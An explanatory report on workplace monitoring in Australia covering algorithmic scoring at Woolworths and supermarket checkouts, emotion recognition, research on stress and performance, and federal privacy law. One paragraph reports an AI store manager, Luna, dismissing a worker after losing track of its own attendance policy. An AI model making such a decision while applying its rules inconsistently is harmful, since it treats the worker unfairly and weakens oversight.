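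Researchers could measure the gap more directly by asking a sample of employers which tools they use, then asking those employers' staff which of the tools they know about. This would separate workers who don't know about any of the tools from those who know about some, such as the cameras, but not others, such as the keystroke counter. Neither the Minderoo poll nor the union surveys paired employers with their staff.

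### Is the gap closing?

HTI would need figures for both monitoring and awareness from more than one date to support its claim that the gap is "quickly closing". If, for example, awareness rose from 9 to 15 per cent of workers while monitoring rose from 30 to 45 per cent, more workers would know they were monitored, but the share monitored without knowing it would also grow, from 21 to 30 per cent.

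The available surveys do not form a series that can show a trend. The union surveys covered different groups of workers. The oldest possible starting point is *Under The Employer's Eye* (Henderson, Swann and Stanford, November 2018), a study of electronic monitoring in Australian workplaces. Farthing and colleagues cited it for employers' motives and methods, not to measure a trend.

The Finance Sector Union has asked some of its questions more than once. The Australia Today's *Every click is monitored* reported that the share of finance workers who never used AI fell from 24 to 13 per cent in a year, while the share who thought AI threatened their jobs rose from 60 to 70 per cent. The article also said that concerns about monitoring were "accelerating", but gave only the latest figure. Talbot Mills compared public opinion on AI in August 2025 and January 2026, but the comparisons that the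 Safe AI Campaign published do not include monitoring at work. Talbot Mills could start measuring change over time by repeating the Minderoo questions with the same wording and reporting the answers of people in paid work separately.

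## How monitoring data become scores, warnings and dismissals

Employers can use software to record what workers do and to make decisions about them. Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, time or rate work, or to discipline workers, with little or no human judgement. In supplementary evidence to the Victorian inquiry, the Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024) listed uses of algorithmic management ranging from calculating schedules and deadlines to informing decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

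Many of these decisions, such as those about rosters and pay, involve no accusation against a worker. *Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws*, a statement by the shop and warehouse workers' union, the SDA, includes an account from a supermarket manager whose roster fell from about 342 hours to 329 after a review. The manager said staff had to "trust the curve" without knowing how the company had worked out the hours. Another retail worker said the staffing algorithm did not adjust when somebody called in sick. Farthing and colleagues write that Uber and other rideshare companies have reportedly used data on drivers to set the pay for each ride, pushing it towards the lowest amount drivers will accept.

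A worker who loses hours or pay in this way may have nothing specific to dispute, and may not know that monitoring data played a part. Someone given a warning at least knows about it and can ask what it is based on.

### From an event to a decision

A warning may start with thousands of small records. Software turns them into a rate, compares the rate with a target and sends an alert if the worker misses it. A manager or the software then acts on the alert. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical checkout system.

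| Step | At the checkout | How errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A scanner and a camera record each item that passes the cashier | The camera mistakes a customer's own bag for an unscanned item |
| Metric | Software divides the cashier's errors by the items scanned | It counts a smudged barcode the same as a skipped item |
| Comparison | Software compares the rate with a target or with other cashiers | The target makes no allowance for rush hours, or the sample is too small |
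| Alert | Software notifies a manager when the rate crosses a threshold | The message leaves out the footage and the circumstances |
| Action | A manager or the software issues a warning | Nobody asks the cashier what happened |

Mistakes at an early step carry through to later ones. A manager who sees only "0.18 per cent" cannot tell how many of the errors came from the camera. Because the score is then checked against a threshold, one misread bag could determine whether a cashier gets a warning.

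The choice of metric can do more damage than faulty records. Farthing and colleagues pointed out that counting output works for a narrow task such as picking fruit, but much less well for customer service. A cashier who helps a frail customer pack will scan fewer items that hour, and the log will record only the lower number. The Finance Sector Union objected to keystroke counts in offices for much the same reason.

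Comparing workers with their colleagues is also flawed, because a ranking always puts somebody last. An employer that warns the slowest tenth of its staff every month will keep issuing warnings no matter how much everyone improves.

### The Woolworths Framework

The best-known Australian example comes from Woolworths warehouses. Coles and Woolworths together control almost two-thirds of the country's grocery market (Kelly 2024, *The secret sauce of Coles’ and Woolworths’ profits*), so the way either measures work affects a large part of the industry.

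Woolworths called its system, which included workers' headsets, the Coaching and Productivity Framework. Noack reports in *‘Orwellian’: Woolworths workers’ putting safety at risk under ‘punitive’ tracking system* that an algorithm predicted how long each task should take and that each worker received an efficiency score out of 100 for the shift. Workers whose pick rate fell below 100 per cent could face discipline, according to Farthing and colleagues.

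A simple version of such a score divides the time allowed by the time taken. For example, if the algorithm allows 400 minutes for a shift's orders and a worker takes 420, the score is 400 / 420, or about 95 per cent. The worker may have picked slowly, or picked at the expected speed and then waited 20 minutes behind a broken-down forklift. The score is the same in both cases unless somebody records the delay and the system subtracts it. Critics of the Framework said it failed to account for incidents like this, or for differences between workers.

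Scores also depend on how a company sets the allowed time. If it allows the time a typical worker needs, roughly half of all shifts will score below 100 per cent even when nobody is slacking. An average is reasonable for planning but too high for a minimum. A company that wants a minimum has to set it well below the average score, or look at a worker's scores over many shifts and ask about the low ones.

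An employer can reasonably argue that engineered standards judge everyone by the same measure instead of a supervisor's impression, and that they can allow for an order's heavier boxes or longer route. The word "coaching" in the Framework's name also suggests a milder use, in which a low score leads to training. But Noack reported that the workers complained of pushing themselves to the limit, and compromising their safety, to meet increasingly "unrealistic" standards.

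In November 2024, more than 1,500 workers went on strike. Farthing and colleagues described dissatisfaction with the Framework as one factor in the strike, which cut Woolworths' profits by an estimated $140 million. That estimate covers the whole dispute, not just the Framework's part in it. The strike shows that workers can use collective bargaining to contest the standard behind a scoring system as well as individual scores.

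Workers elsewhere have described similar systems. A distribution centre worker told the SDA about getting a warning after slowing down "even for a moment". An online order picker said the software sometimes gave tasks to people who were already overloaded, and that there was "no way to flag if you need a break". The union published these accounts to support a new safety law in New South Wales. An employer could fix the design fault the picker described by giving workers a way to report a problem before the system scores them.

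### A final warning for one error in 533 items

Retail workers now face this kind of measurement at the checkout too. Monash University's *Workers in Transition* (2025) draws on interviews with 30 sales workers about technologies including scanners, headsets, automated rostering and "assisted cashier systems".

The supermarket cashier who received a final written warning had a measured error rate of 0.18 per cent, which The News International put at roughly one mistake in every 533 items. A final warning is normally the last step before dismissal and often follows earlier warnings, so the cashier may have had a disciplinary record. However, an employer can also go straight to a final warning over something it considers serious.

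Employment minister Rishworth described a similar case in her July speech, *Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees’ Association National Officials Meeting*. She said a new checkout system immediately issued an automatic warning to a retail worker with 20 years of excellent service after finding that the worker had scanned "a couple of items" incorrectly.

The two accounts could concern the same person. At a rate of one error in 533 items, a cashier would make two mistakes in about 1,070 items, which a busy cashier can scan in one shift. But Rishworth gave no error rate and did not call the warning final, and neither The News International nor EconoTimes linked the two stories. It is safer to treat them as separate reports, though they may not be two independent examples.

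Whether 0.18 per cent is a bad rate depends on how many items the cashier scanned and how often other cashiers make mistakes. A small sample can make a perfectly ordinary worker look careless. Suppose that every cashier in a chain has the same true error rate of 0.15 per cent, and that the system assesses each of them on 5,000 items. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the supermarket. The expected number of errors is:

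5,000 × 0.0015 = 7.5

Some cashiers will make fewer errors than this and some more, purely by luck. A rate of 0.18 per cent means nine errors in 5,000 items. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of nine or more:

P(9 or more) = 1 − e^(−7.5) × (7.5⁰/0! + 7.5¹/1! + … + 7.5⁸/8!) ≈ 0.34

About 34 of every 100 cashiers would thus have a measured rate of 0.18 per cent or worse, although all are equally careful. If the company measured the rate every month, about 99 per cent of cashiers would reach that level by chance at least once in a year, and any warnings they received for it would be undeserved.

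More data would reduce the problem. Over 50,000 items the expected number of errors is 75, and the chance of 90 or more is only about 5 per cent. The result also depends on the error rate among other cashiers. If their true rate were 0.02 per cent, a cashier with the same skill would expect one error in 5,000 items and would make nine or more in about one in a million batches of that size. The supermarket would then have good reason to investigate, though the cause might still be a faulty scanner or a checkout that handles more loose fruit.

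The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors may cluster, which would make chance results even more extreme. For example, one wrong price label can produce a dozen errors in an afternoon. The system's own mistakes would also add to the count.

### Software that infers feelings

Somebody can check a scanning error on video, but there is no similar record for checking an emotion recognition result, because nobody else can observe what a worker felt.

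Developers typically build these tools by collecting faces, voices or sentences and having people label them as, say, angry or calm. A model then learns which features go with each label. These may be the corners of the mouth and the position of the brows in a face, the pitch, loudness and speed of a voice, or the choice of words in a text. The tool labels or scores new material by how closely it resembles the labelled examples. At best, the model learns how an expression looked or sounded to the people who labelled it. If they mistook frowns of concentration for anger, the software may label similar frowns as angry.

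The Finance Sector Union told a parliamentary inquiry about a recorded conversation in which one of its members remarked that "unfortunately it's been really rainy lately". An AI tool suggested that the conversation had a negative sentiment. Any supervisor listening to the recording would have understood that the member was making small talk about the weather, but the word "unfortunately" probably turns up more often in unhappy conversations. Farthing and colleagues, retelling the example, wrote that the tool had adversely affected the member.

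They argued that software cannot reliably identify human emotions, because emotions are complex and differ from person to person. They considered the tools even less reliable for some groups, including ethnic minorities and people with disability, because of unrepresentative training data and assumptions in the design. In one documented case, an emotion recognition system rated black faces as angrier than white faces, even when both were smiling. This one case does not show how often the products now on sale make errors. Newer language models may well handle a remark about rain better, but even with a model that understood language better, an employer could not tell whether a polite worker was content.

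Even a tool with high overall accuracy can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 calls are hostile, and the tool catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49 calls. The vendor could advertise the tool as about 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies that share of all calls correctly. But only 18 of its 67 alerts, or about 27 per cent, are correct. If the tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary calls by workers with a certain accent, those workers would get twice as many false alerts as their colleagues for the same conduct.

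Employers have used emotion analysis to assess job applicants, and Farthing and colleagues reported its use to evaluate engagement, attitudes and conflict at work. A worker has little chance of rebutting such a score. If the software labels a voice "angry" without giving a reason, the worker can deny being angry but has no reasoning to dispute.

### What a human reviewer can change

Rishworth argued that a manager reviewing the retail worker's performance could easily have recognised human error. A reviewer with enough time can watch the footage, ask for an explanation and look at the worker's history. They can also decide that two mistakes do not matter, which a fixed threshold does not allow.

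Human review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the score. A reviewer with 60 alerts to clear in an hour has a minute for each and will probably approve most of them. Managers may also have an incentive to agree with the software if they have to justify only the decisions that override it. Big Brother Watch (2024) called the alternative "meaningful human involvement". In practice, this would require a reviewer who can see the underlying records, understands how the system calculates the score, and has the authority to reject it.

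The worker also needs access to the records. The United Workers Union said its members found workplace surveillance "opaque", and a worker who cannot see the data can hardly point out that a colleague was using the same login. According to Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns*, the GAO's review in the United States concluded that monitoring tools can unfairly influence employment decisions if they are used without transparency, guardrails and a clear understanding of the technology's limits.

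Britain's Trades Union Congress has called for a legal right to human review of AI decisions, so that workers can challenge unfair or discriminatory ones, OHS Reps' *What is intrusive workplace surveillance?* reported. IEU Victoria Tasmania's *Workplace surveillance* describes an Uber Eats worker who argued that racially biased facial recognition checks had locked him out of the app. He later received a settlement, though that is not a finding that the checks were biased. Review before the lockout would have let him keep working, whereas a worker who is already locked out earns nothing from the app while waiting for a review.

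In August 2026 Luna, an AI system that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Many human managers would have done the same on that record. However, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it before acting. Even if its lateness data were accurate, the worker's treatment still depended on whether Luna applied its policy consistently.

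### Monitoring data as evidence

An eligible Australian employee who loses a job over monitoring data can claim unfair dismissal. The Fair Work Commission then considers, among other things, whether the employer had a valid reason and whether the worker had a chance to respond. An employer that relied on a score therefore has to persuade the Commission that the conduct behind the score occurred.

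Monitoring data can help an employer defend a dismissal. In *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group Services* (2023), an insurer had reviewed the computer activity of a consultant who worked from home, found long periods with few or no keystrokes, and dismissed her. She disputed the data and said she had been working, but the Fair Work Commission accepted the insurer's evidence and found that it had a valid reason. The insurer also had other complaints about her work, including missed deadlines, so its case did not rest on keystrokes alone. Keystroke data were also better suited to assessing whether she was working than how well she worked, since weeks with hardly any activity need an explanation when the job is done on a computer.

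In the Irish Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision*, an employer accused a worker of dishonestly passing items through a self-scanner during a night shift. The employer presented extensive CCTV images and said it had carried out a careful investigation and a disciplinary process. It said the worker's only explanation was "human error", which is also how Rishworth accounted for the Australian worker's mistakes. A scanner log can show that an item went through unpaid, but not whether the person meant it to. To establish intent, an employer needs other evidence, such as footage of repeated and deliberate movements, and has to hear the worker's answer.

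The cashier with the final warning could not yet test the data in this way, because workers cannot use unfair dismissal law to challenge a warning unless the employer has ended the job. If the employer later dismisses the worker over a further mistake, the Commission can consider the earlier warning, but the footage of the original errors may no longer exist by then.

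## What monitoring does for employers and to workers

Employers can use the data behind warnings and dismissals for other purposes too, such as preventing accidents, catching thieves and settling disputes. Studies have measured clear benefits from particular uses of monitoring, such as reducing theft or dangerous driving. The evidence that monitoring improves work in general is much weaker, and many studies link monitoring to stress.

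### The employers' case

Safety is the strongest argument for monitoring. Employers are responsible for workers whom no supervisor can see, such as miners underground or drivers on remote roads at night. After a rockfall, a tracking system can show rescuers where to look. In a van, a fatigue sensor may prevent a crash, and a GPS unit can guide an ambulance to the driver if one happens.

Clemens (2025) extends the argument to hospitals in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*. Clemens imagines a system that reminds staff to wash their hands between patients, and wearables that recommend a break when someone shows signs of fatigue. ITIF, the US technology policy think tank that published the report, complains that critics see such technology only as a means of surveillance. It thinks this attitude delays the benefits and encourages unproductive regulation.

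Employers also have to protect other people's information. A bank needs to check who is opening its customers' records, and to notice if one account copies thousands of files at midnight. Some employers must keep records to show regulators that they have obeyed the law. The same records can help settle disputes, as the insurer's keystroke data did at the Fair Work Commission. Footage can also clear a worker falsely accused by a customer.

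With remote staff, the employer's main concern is usually effort. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) explains this concern through agency theory, an economic account of people who work on someone else's behalf. Workers know more about their own effort than the employer paying for it does, so some will do less than they agreed to. Monitoring narrows this gap in knowledge, so the theory predicts that output will rise.

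Some field studies have found gains of this kind. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 US restaurants whose owners installed software that flags signs of staff theft. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study compared those that already had it with those that did not. Theft fell and revenue rose, by about 7 per cent according to an early version of the study. The gains came mostly from existing staff changing their behaviour, not from managers replacing them.

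In a 2017 study, Bell and colleagues tested monitoring systems in 315 vehicles at two US companies. Drivers whose only feedback on harsh manoeuvres was a warning light in the cab did not improve significantly more than a control group. When supervisors also reviewed video of risky moments with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell by about half relative to the control group.

Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific target. *The Invisible Eye*, a paper in the journal Personnel Psychology, found better call quality in call centres where workers were assessed more often.

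Theft, harsh braking and fuel use are specific enough for a device to record fairly well, and less of each is better. Most office jobs have no such measure. The driving study also suggests that much of the benefit came from the coaching, which takes supervisors' time, so an employer that buys the cameras but skips the coaching may gain little. According to Biometric Update, the GAO likewise concluded that digital surveillance can improve safety and efficiency but that the benefits depend wholly on how employers use it.

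### Performance, stress and rule-breaking

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are less encouraging for employers. Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples from 63 studies. Some were experiments, while others compared monitored with unmonitored groups or asked workers how much monitoring they experienced. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

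| Outcome | Samples | Participants | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff, and stress follows a bell curve in both halves. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could seriously harm people who are monitored for hours a day over many years.

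*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger link with stress, at 0.19 across 21 samples, and a small improvement in how well people did their main tasks. The expanded journal version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), covered 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but the link with stress remained. The two research teams drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

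It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. In the Siegel analysis, the correlation was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random, and employers can most easily monitor simple, repetitive jobs, which may be stressful anyway. But the laboratory studies may miss a real effect, because their participants had little to lose. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no risk of a final warning if they were slow.

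Several things could explain why performance does not improve on average. Workers may concentrate on whatever the system measures and neglect the rest, as Siegel and colleagues report from earlier research. For example, a call centre agent whose employer times every call can finish more calls by hurrying customers off the phone. Workers who feel distrusted may also put in less effort, or retaliate by breaking rules. That would explain the positive correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking, but employers may also install monitoring because staff are already breaking rules. Only one of the studies of rule-breaking took place in a laboratory, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explains the correlation.

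The average effect of zero mainly weakens the claim that monitoring makes people more productive. It does not refute the employers' case on safety or theft. For example, a tracker that helps rescuers find a miner is worth having even if it does not make miners work faster.

Monitoring may also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. The Victorian inquiry found that excessive surveillance can increase absenteeism and turnover, according to OHS Reps. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, such as by camera or phone recording, lowered their job satisfaction and commitment. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary by the US business ethics group Ethical Systems, describes a study in which people were less likely to accept a job at a company with high levels of monitoring. The usual justifications for monitoring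 did not make the company seem more ethical to them. The summary says monitoring may increase turnover indirectly, by making people less satisfied and therefore more likely to leave.

In *The power of precision*, Deng, Lu and colleagues followed employees in conventional jobs over several rounds of data collection and concluded that algorithmic monitoring and performance management can improve wellbeing by making the organisation seem fairer. This is plausible for workers whose managers have had favourites. The finding also suggests the benefit would disappear if staff came to see the scores as wrong or arbitrary, as many did at Woolworths.

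Most of this research also predates current AI tools. Half of the studies in the Siegel analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. Only four were Australian. In 2020 Ravid and colleagues found few studies of monitoring that targets thoughts, feelings or the body. The averages are therefore weak evidence about emotion recognition, or about software that combines every record of a worker's day.

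### How purpose, intrusiveness and openness change the effect

The way an employer monitors seems to affect workers' attitudes more than their stress. In their 2020 analysis, Ravid and colleagues grouped studies by the purpose participants were given for the monitoring. The correlation with task performance was 0.20 for monitoring for safety or administration, 0.08 for monitoring to assess performance, and −0.05 for monitoring without a stated purpose, which was not distinguishable from zero. The correlation with stress was similar for all three, between 0.15 and 0.19, though the safety figure came from only four samples and could be due to chance. No study had measured stress under monitoring meant purely for training.

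Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that the purpose of monitoring matters, because their estimates were too imprecise. They did find a difference between systems that gave workers feedback, where monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, and systems that did not, where the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. These results are tentative because only two to four samples included feedback or targets, but they fit the complaints about Woolworths' Framework, which gave workers a target and a score for every shift.

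This is consistent with the driving study, in which the improvement came from feedback. A supervisor watched the video with the driver and explained what to do differently. A worker who sees a score at the end of a shift learns that they were slow, but not how to be faster or whether the delay was their fault.

More intrusive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), though the second figure came from only six samples. Ravid and colleagues counted monitoring as more intrusive if it covered more activities, singled out individuals or gave them less control. Workers with some control over how and when their employer monitored them had better attitudes (0.24). An employer could act on this finding cheaply, for instance by letting drivers switch off a tracker outside working hours.

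Openness also correlated with more positive attitudes (0.24 across 13 samples), and workers who knew more about the monitoring thought it fairer. Only two studies measured how openness affected stress, too few for Ravid and colleagues to analyse. Employers therefore have good evidence that staff react better to open monitoring, but not that openness makes it less stressful.

The openness studies also do not directly compare disclosed with undisclosed monitoring. Ravid and colleagues treated openness as a scale from no information to full details, and many people near the bottom of that scale still know they are being monitored. A proper test would need one group that knows it is monitored, one that is monitored without knowing it, and one that is not monitored. Researchers would struggle to get ethical approval to record people secretly at work for months, and an employer that already does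 so is unlikely to volunteer for a study.

### What Australian workers and unions have reported

The testimony in HTI's two reports describes experiences much worse than the averages. The Australian Workers Union blamed a productivity-tracking tool for the panic attacks that staff at the warehouse reportedly had before work. The union told HTI that it was dehumanising for people "to be monitored second to second", according to Information Age, and said that workers whose toilet breaks were monitored felt resentful and often ashamed. The young woman whose employer kept her on Zoom all day found the surveillance "extremely intimidating".

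The March snapshot includes similar accounts. One Australian worker said, "I feel like a robot. I feel constantly monitored". Another described trying to concentrate while knowing a camera was on the entire time. In the most serious account, the Victorian Trades Hall Council described surveillance that had created a "highly dysfunctional and negative" workplace, where one worker died by suicide and two others were on suicide watch.

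The cause is hard to isolate in most of these accounts. The warehouse workers may have dreaded the tool itself, the pace it set, or the discipline that could follow a low score. An employer could have demanded the same pace with a stopwatch. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the account of the worker's death does not establish that monitoring led to it. The young woman's story is clearer because she said she left because of surveillance, and she gave up her income to do so.

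The accounts are still compatible with the small average effects in the research. If monitoring barely affects 95 workers in 100 and makes the other five seriously ill, the average effect will be small. Meta-analyses are poor at detecting such cases, and surveys of current staff miss people who have already quit. Testimony can alert a regulator to severe harm that is hidden in an average, but the regulator would need injury claims or a representative survey to find out how common that harm is.

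Some of the reported harms are physical. Farthing and colleagues warned that productivity tools can discourage breaks and push people to work at a pace they cannot sustain, which raises the risk of accidents and strain injuries. They also cited evidence from the Transport Workers' Union that drivers pressured to meet unrealistic targets may be more likely to crash. The same tracking device can therefore make drivers safer or less safe, depending on whether the employer rewards smooth driving or fast deliveries. These harms are also relevant to employers' legal duty to control psychological and physical risks at work.

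### Union activity and the most heavily monitored workers

Monitoring can weaken the unions that might otherwise negotiate limits on it. An employer can search emails for the word "union" and analyse data to predict who is likely to join one. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a paper from a US privacy organisation, calls the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove organisers "algorithmic unionbusting". It concedes that the practice can be hard to identify. An employer that dismisses an organiser for a low productivity score may have treated everyone with that score the same way, or may have looked for a score to justify a decision it had already made.

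The March snapshot cites two Australian press reports. In 2017 the Australian Financial Review reported that the mining company Glencore had been ordered to stop "quasi-militaristic" surveillance of members of the CFMEU, a mining and construction union. In 2020 The Guardian reported that Amazon denied planning to spy on workers in Sydney to stop them from unionising. The Guardian report is not evidence that the spying took place.

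Employers who monitor workers can discourage union members without looking for them. A worker who thinks managers read the office chat may avoid discussing pay there, even if nobody reads it. Researchers would struggle to measure how many conversations workers avoid for this reason.

Farthing and colleagues reported that low-skilled workers and those with little autonomy or bargaining power are monitored more and suffer more from it. These groups include many young people, women and migrants. Women are also more likely to have flexible work arrangements, which can bring monitoring into their homes. In California, a policy brief by the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center found that AI surveillance especially affected workers in transport, distribution and logistics, who reported more stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline.

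Part of the difference probably comes from the work, since software can count parcels more easily than it can assess legal advice. Bargaining power also matters. A senior lawyer who objects to a webcam can threaten to leave, while a migrant whose visa depends on the job may have to accept it. Monitoring can also affect people differently even when an employer applies it equally. For example, someone with a bad back will find a standard pick rate harder to meet.

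### Harms to workers who do not know

HTI argues that monitoring distresses workers and that most of them do not know its full extent. These claims are compatible, because workers can worry about the monitoring they know of while being unaware of the rest. Workers cannot feel stressed by monitoring they neither know about nor suspect, but some harms do not depend on their feelings.

Workers feel stress, resentment or shame about monitoring only if they believe someone is monitoring them. The belief can be mistaken, and a dummy camera may cause as much anxiety as a real one. Self-censorship and skipping breaks to look busy also depend on this belief. Nearly all the research on stress and job satisfaction concerns harms of this kind.

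People can lose privacy without knowing it. If Safetrac's software recorded a conversation between family members, they lost control over who could hear it, even if nobody at home knew. A recording that nobody has played still puts the family at risk, because the employer can play it later and a thief could steal it. Farthing and colleagues also warned that workers' data could reach fraudsters, or third parties that use it for targeted advertising.

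Unfair decisions can also affect workers who don't know they are monitored. If hidden software wrongly rates an employee as idle, they may lose shifts or a promotion and assume the cause was the economy or a better candidate. The harm may be greater than with open monitoring, because someone who doesn't know a score exists cannot correct it.

Secret monitoring also denies workers the chance to object. A worker who knows about a microphone can complain, call the union, make private calls elsewhere or look for another job. In November 2026 Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, told the parliamentary committee on AI that workers faced intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions with little meaningful consultation (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*).

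Workers who discover hidden monitoring can also suffer the stress. Safetrac's employees had to reconsider two months of conversations they had thought were private, and some reported anxiety and depression.

Telling workers about monitoring could therefore make some of them more stressed, at least at first. That is a reason to limit what employers collect, not to keep it secret, since secrecy would leave the other harms in place. Employers who hide their tools also lose the deterrent effect, because a hidden camera that may catch a thief cannot discourage theft by staff who do not know about it.

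## What Australian law allows now

No Australian law bans all secret monitoring of workers. Whether a hidden tool is legal depends on the device, the state or territory, the size of the employer and what the worker has been told. New South Wales and the ACT prohibit most covert monitoring by camera, computer or tracking device. Elsewhere, an employer can often record a worker's screen without breaking state law, but every state restricts secretly recording private conversations. Federal privacy law adds less protection than many workers might expect.

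### The federal Privacy Act and its exemptions

The Privacy Act's Australian Privacy Principles regulate how organisations collect, use, store and disclose personal information. An organisation must, for example, tell people that it is collecting their information, and it usually needs consent to collect sensitive information such as health or biometric data. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, advises workers that employers may generally monitor email, internet and computer use if they have told staff. The principles may apply to records from workplace monitoring, such as CCTV footage that does not directly relate to someone's employment.

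Two exemptions narrow the Act considerably. The first is for small businesses. Most organisations with annual turnover of $3 million or less do not have to follow the principles, though some do because of the work they do. Sprintlaw's *Automated Decision Making* gives the example of a physiotherapy clinic that turns over $1.2 million but may still have to comply because it provides a health service.

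The second is the employee records exemption, which applies to private employers of any size. An employer is exempt when its conduct has a direct connection with a person's present or past job there, and also with an "employee record" that it keeps about that person. The OAIC (2015) lists records of performance, conduct, hours, pay, leave, health and union membership as examples of employee records. A productivity score or a log of working hours fits easily within that list.

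The exemption does not cover records about unsuccessful job applicants or volunteers, or the sale of a staff list to a marketing company. It usually does not cover outside firms that handle staff records under contract, so a software vendor that stores recordings for an employer may have duties that the employer does not. Independent contractors are not employees, so they can have more privacy rights against a large client than the client's own staff.

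It is less clear whether the exemption covers everything on a work computer. Under the OAIC's guidance, an email from a worker's bank to their work account may not be an employee record, because it may not relate to their employment. But the OAIC took a broader view in a complaint that led to *Madzikanda v Australian Information Commissioner* (2023). The employer had suspended the worker and made him hand over his work laptop, according to Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm. Mondaq's *I spy* reports that the OAIC decided the information on the laptop was an employee record because the employer's policy made it subject to monitoring. On that reasoning, an employer could widen its exemption by broadening its monitoring policy.

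Other decisions have read the exemption more narrowly. In *ALI and ALJ* (2024), the OAIC found that an employer had breached the Act in handling information about an employee's medical emergency, according to Hohmann and Rowe's *The Privacy Act's employee record exemption tested in ALI and ALJ* (2024). Bird & Bird's *How far does the employee records exemption in the Privacy Act reach?* advises employers that they need "an absolute, exact or precise connection" with the employment relationship. Reviewing a worker's output would probably meet that standard, but keeping a recording of the worker's family might not.

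Employers may also have to follow the principles when they first collect the data, because no employee record exists yet. A Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission took this view in *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019), about a sawmill worker dismissed for refusing to use a fingerprint scanner. Mondaq's *Are employees' details private* likewise advises employers to give notice of collection and seek consent for sensitive information. Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context* is more cautious, saying that employers must give notice if this interpretation is correct. If it is, a large private employer may breach the Act by recording staff without telling them, even if its later use of the files is exempt.

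When parliament extended the Act to private employers, the government accepted that employee records deserved protection but thought workplace law was the better place for it. More than seven years later, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) found that workplace law still did not protect them sufficiently, and noted that Britain and New Zealand had no such exemption for employee records. A later review of the Privacy Act recommended more protection for private sector employees, and the government agreed in principle, but the exemption remains.

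### The December 2026 duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
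2. The decision could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then describe the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved, and distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those it contributes to. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duty extends to ordinary software and to cases where a person makes the final decision. An employer therefore cannot avoid the duty just by having a manager approve each warning. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

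Workers will learn little about their own treatment from the duty. A supermarket could comply by stating that it uses checkout data to help assess performance, without telling any cashier their error rate or how it scores their performance. The OAIC notes that the federal duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and does not require the organisation to notify them. It contrasts this with a Western Australian law, in force since July 2026, that requires the organisations covered to notify people of significant automated decisions and let them request human intervention.

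The duty also does not apply to monitoring, however intrusive, that does not contribute to a significant decision. A private employer may argue that the employee records exemption relieves it of the duty for decisions about current staff. Job applicants are in a better position because the exemption does not necessarily cover them, and Sprintlaw reports that the OAIC has singled out recruitment tools.

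The regulator, the OAIC, can at least penalise organisations that leave out required information. It published its final guidance in September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to Neely's *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (2026), a deficient privacy policy can bring penalties of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. On 3 December, a week before the duty was due to start, the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers.

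### The right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy

Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue under a statutory tort, a civil wrong created by parliament, for serious invasions of privacy. The invasion can be an intrusion, such as watching or recording someone in private, or a misuse of their information. The person suing must show that:

- they had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances
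- the other party acted intentionally or recklessly
- the invasion was serious
- the public interest in their privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

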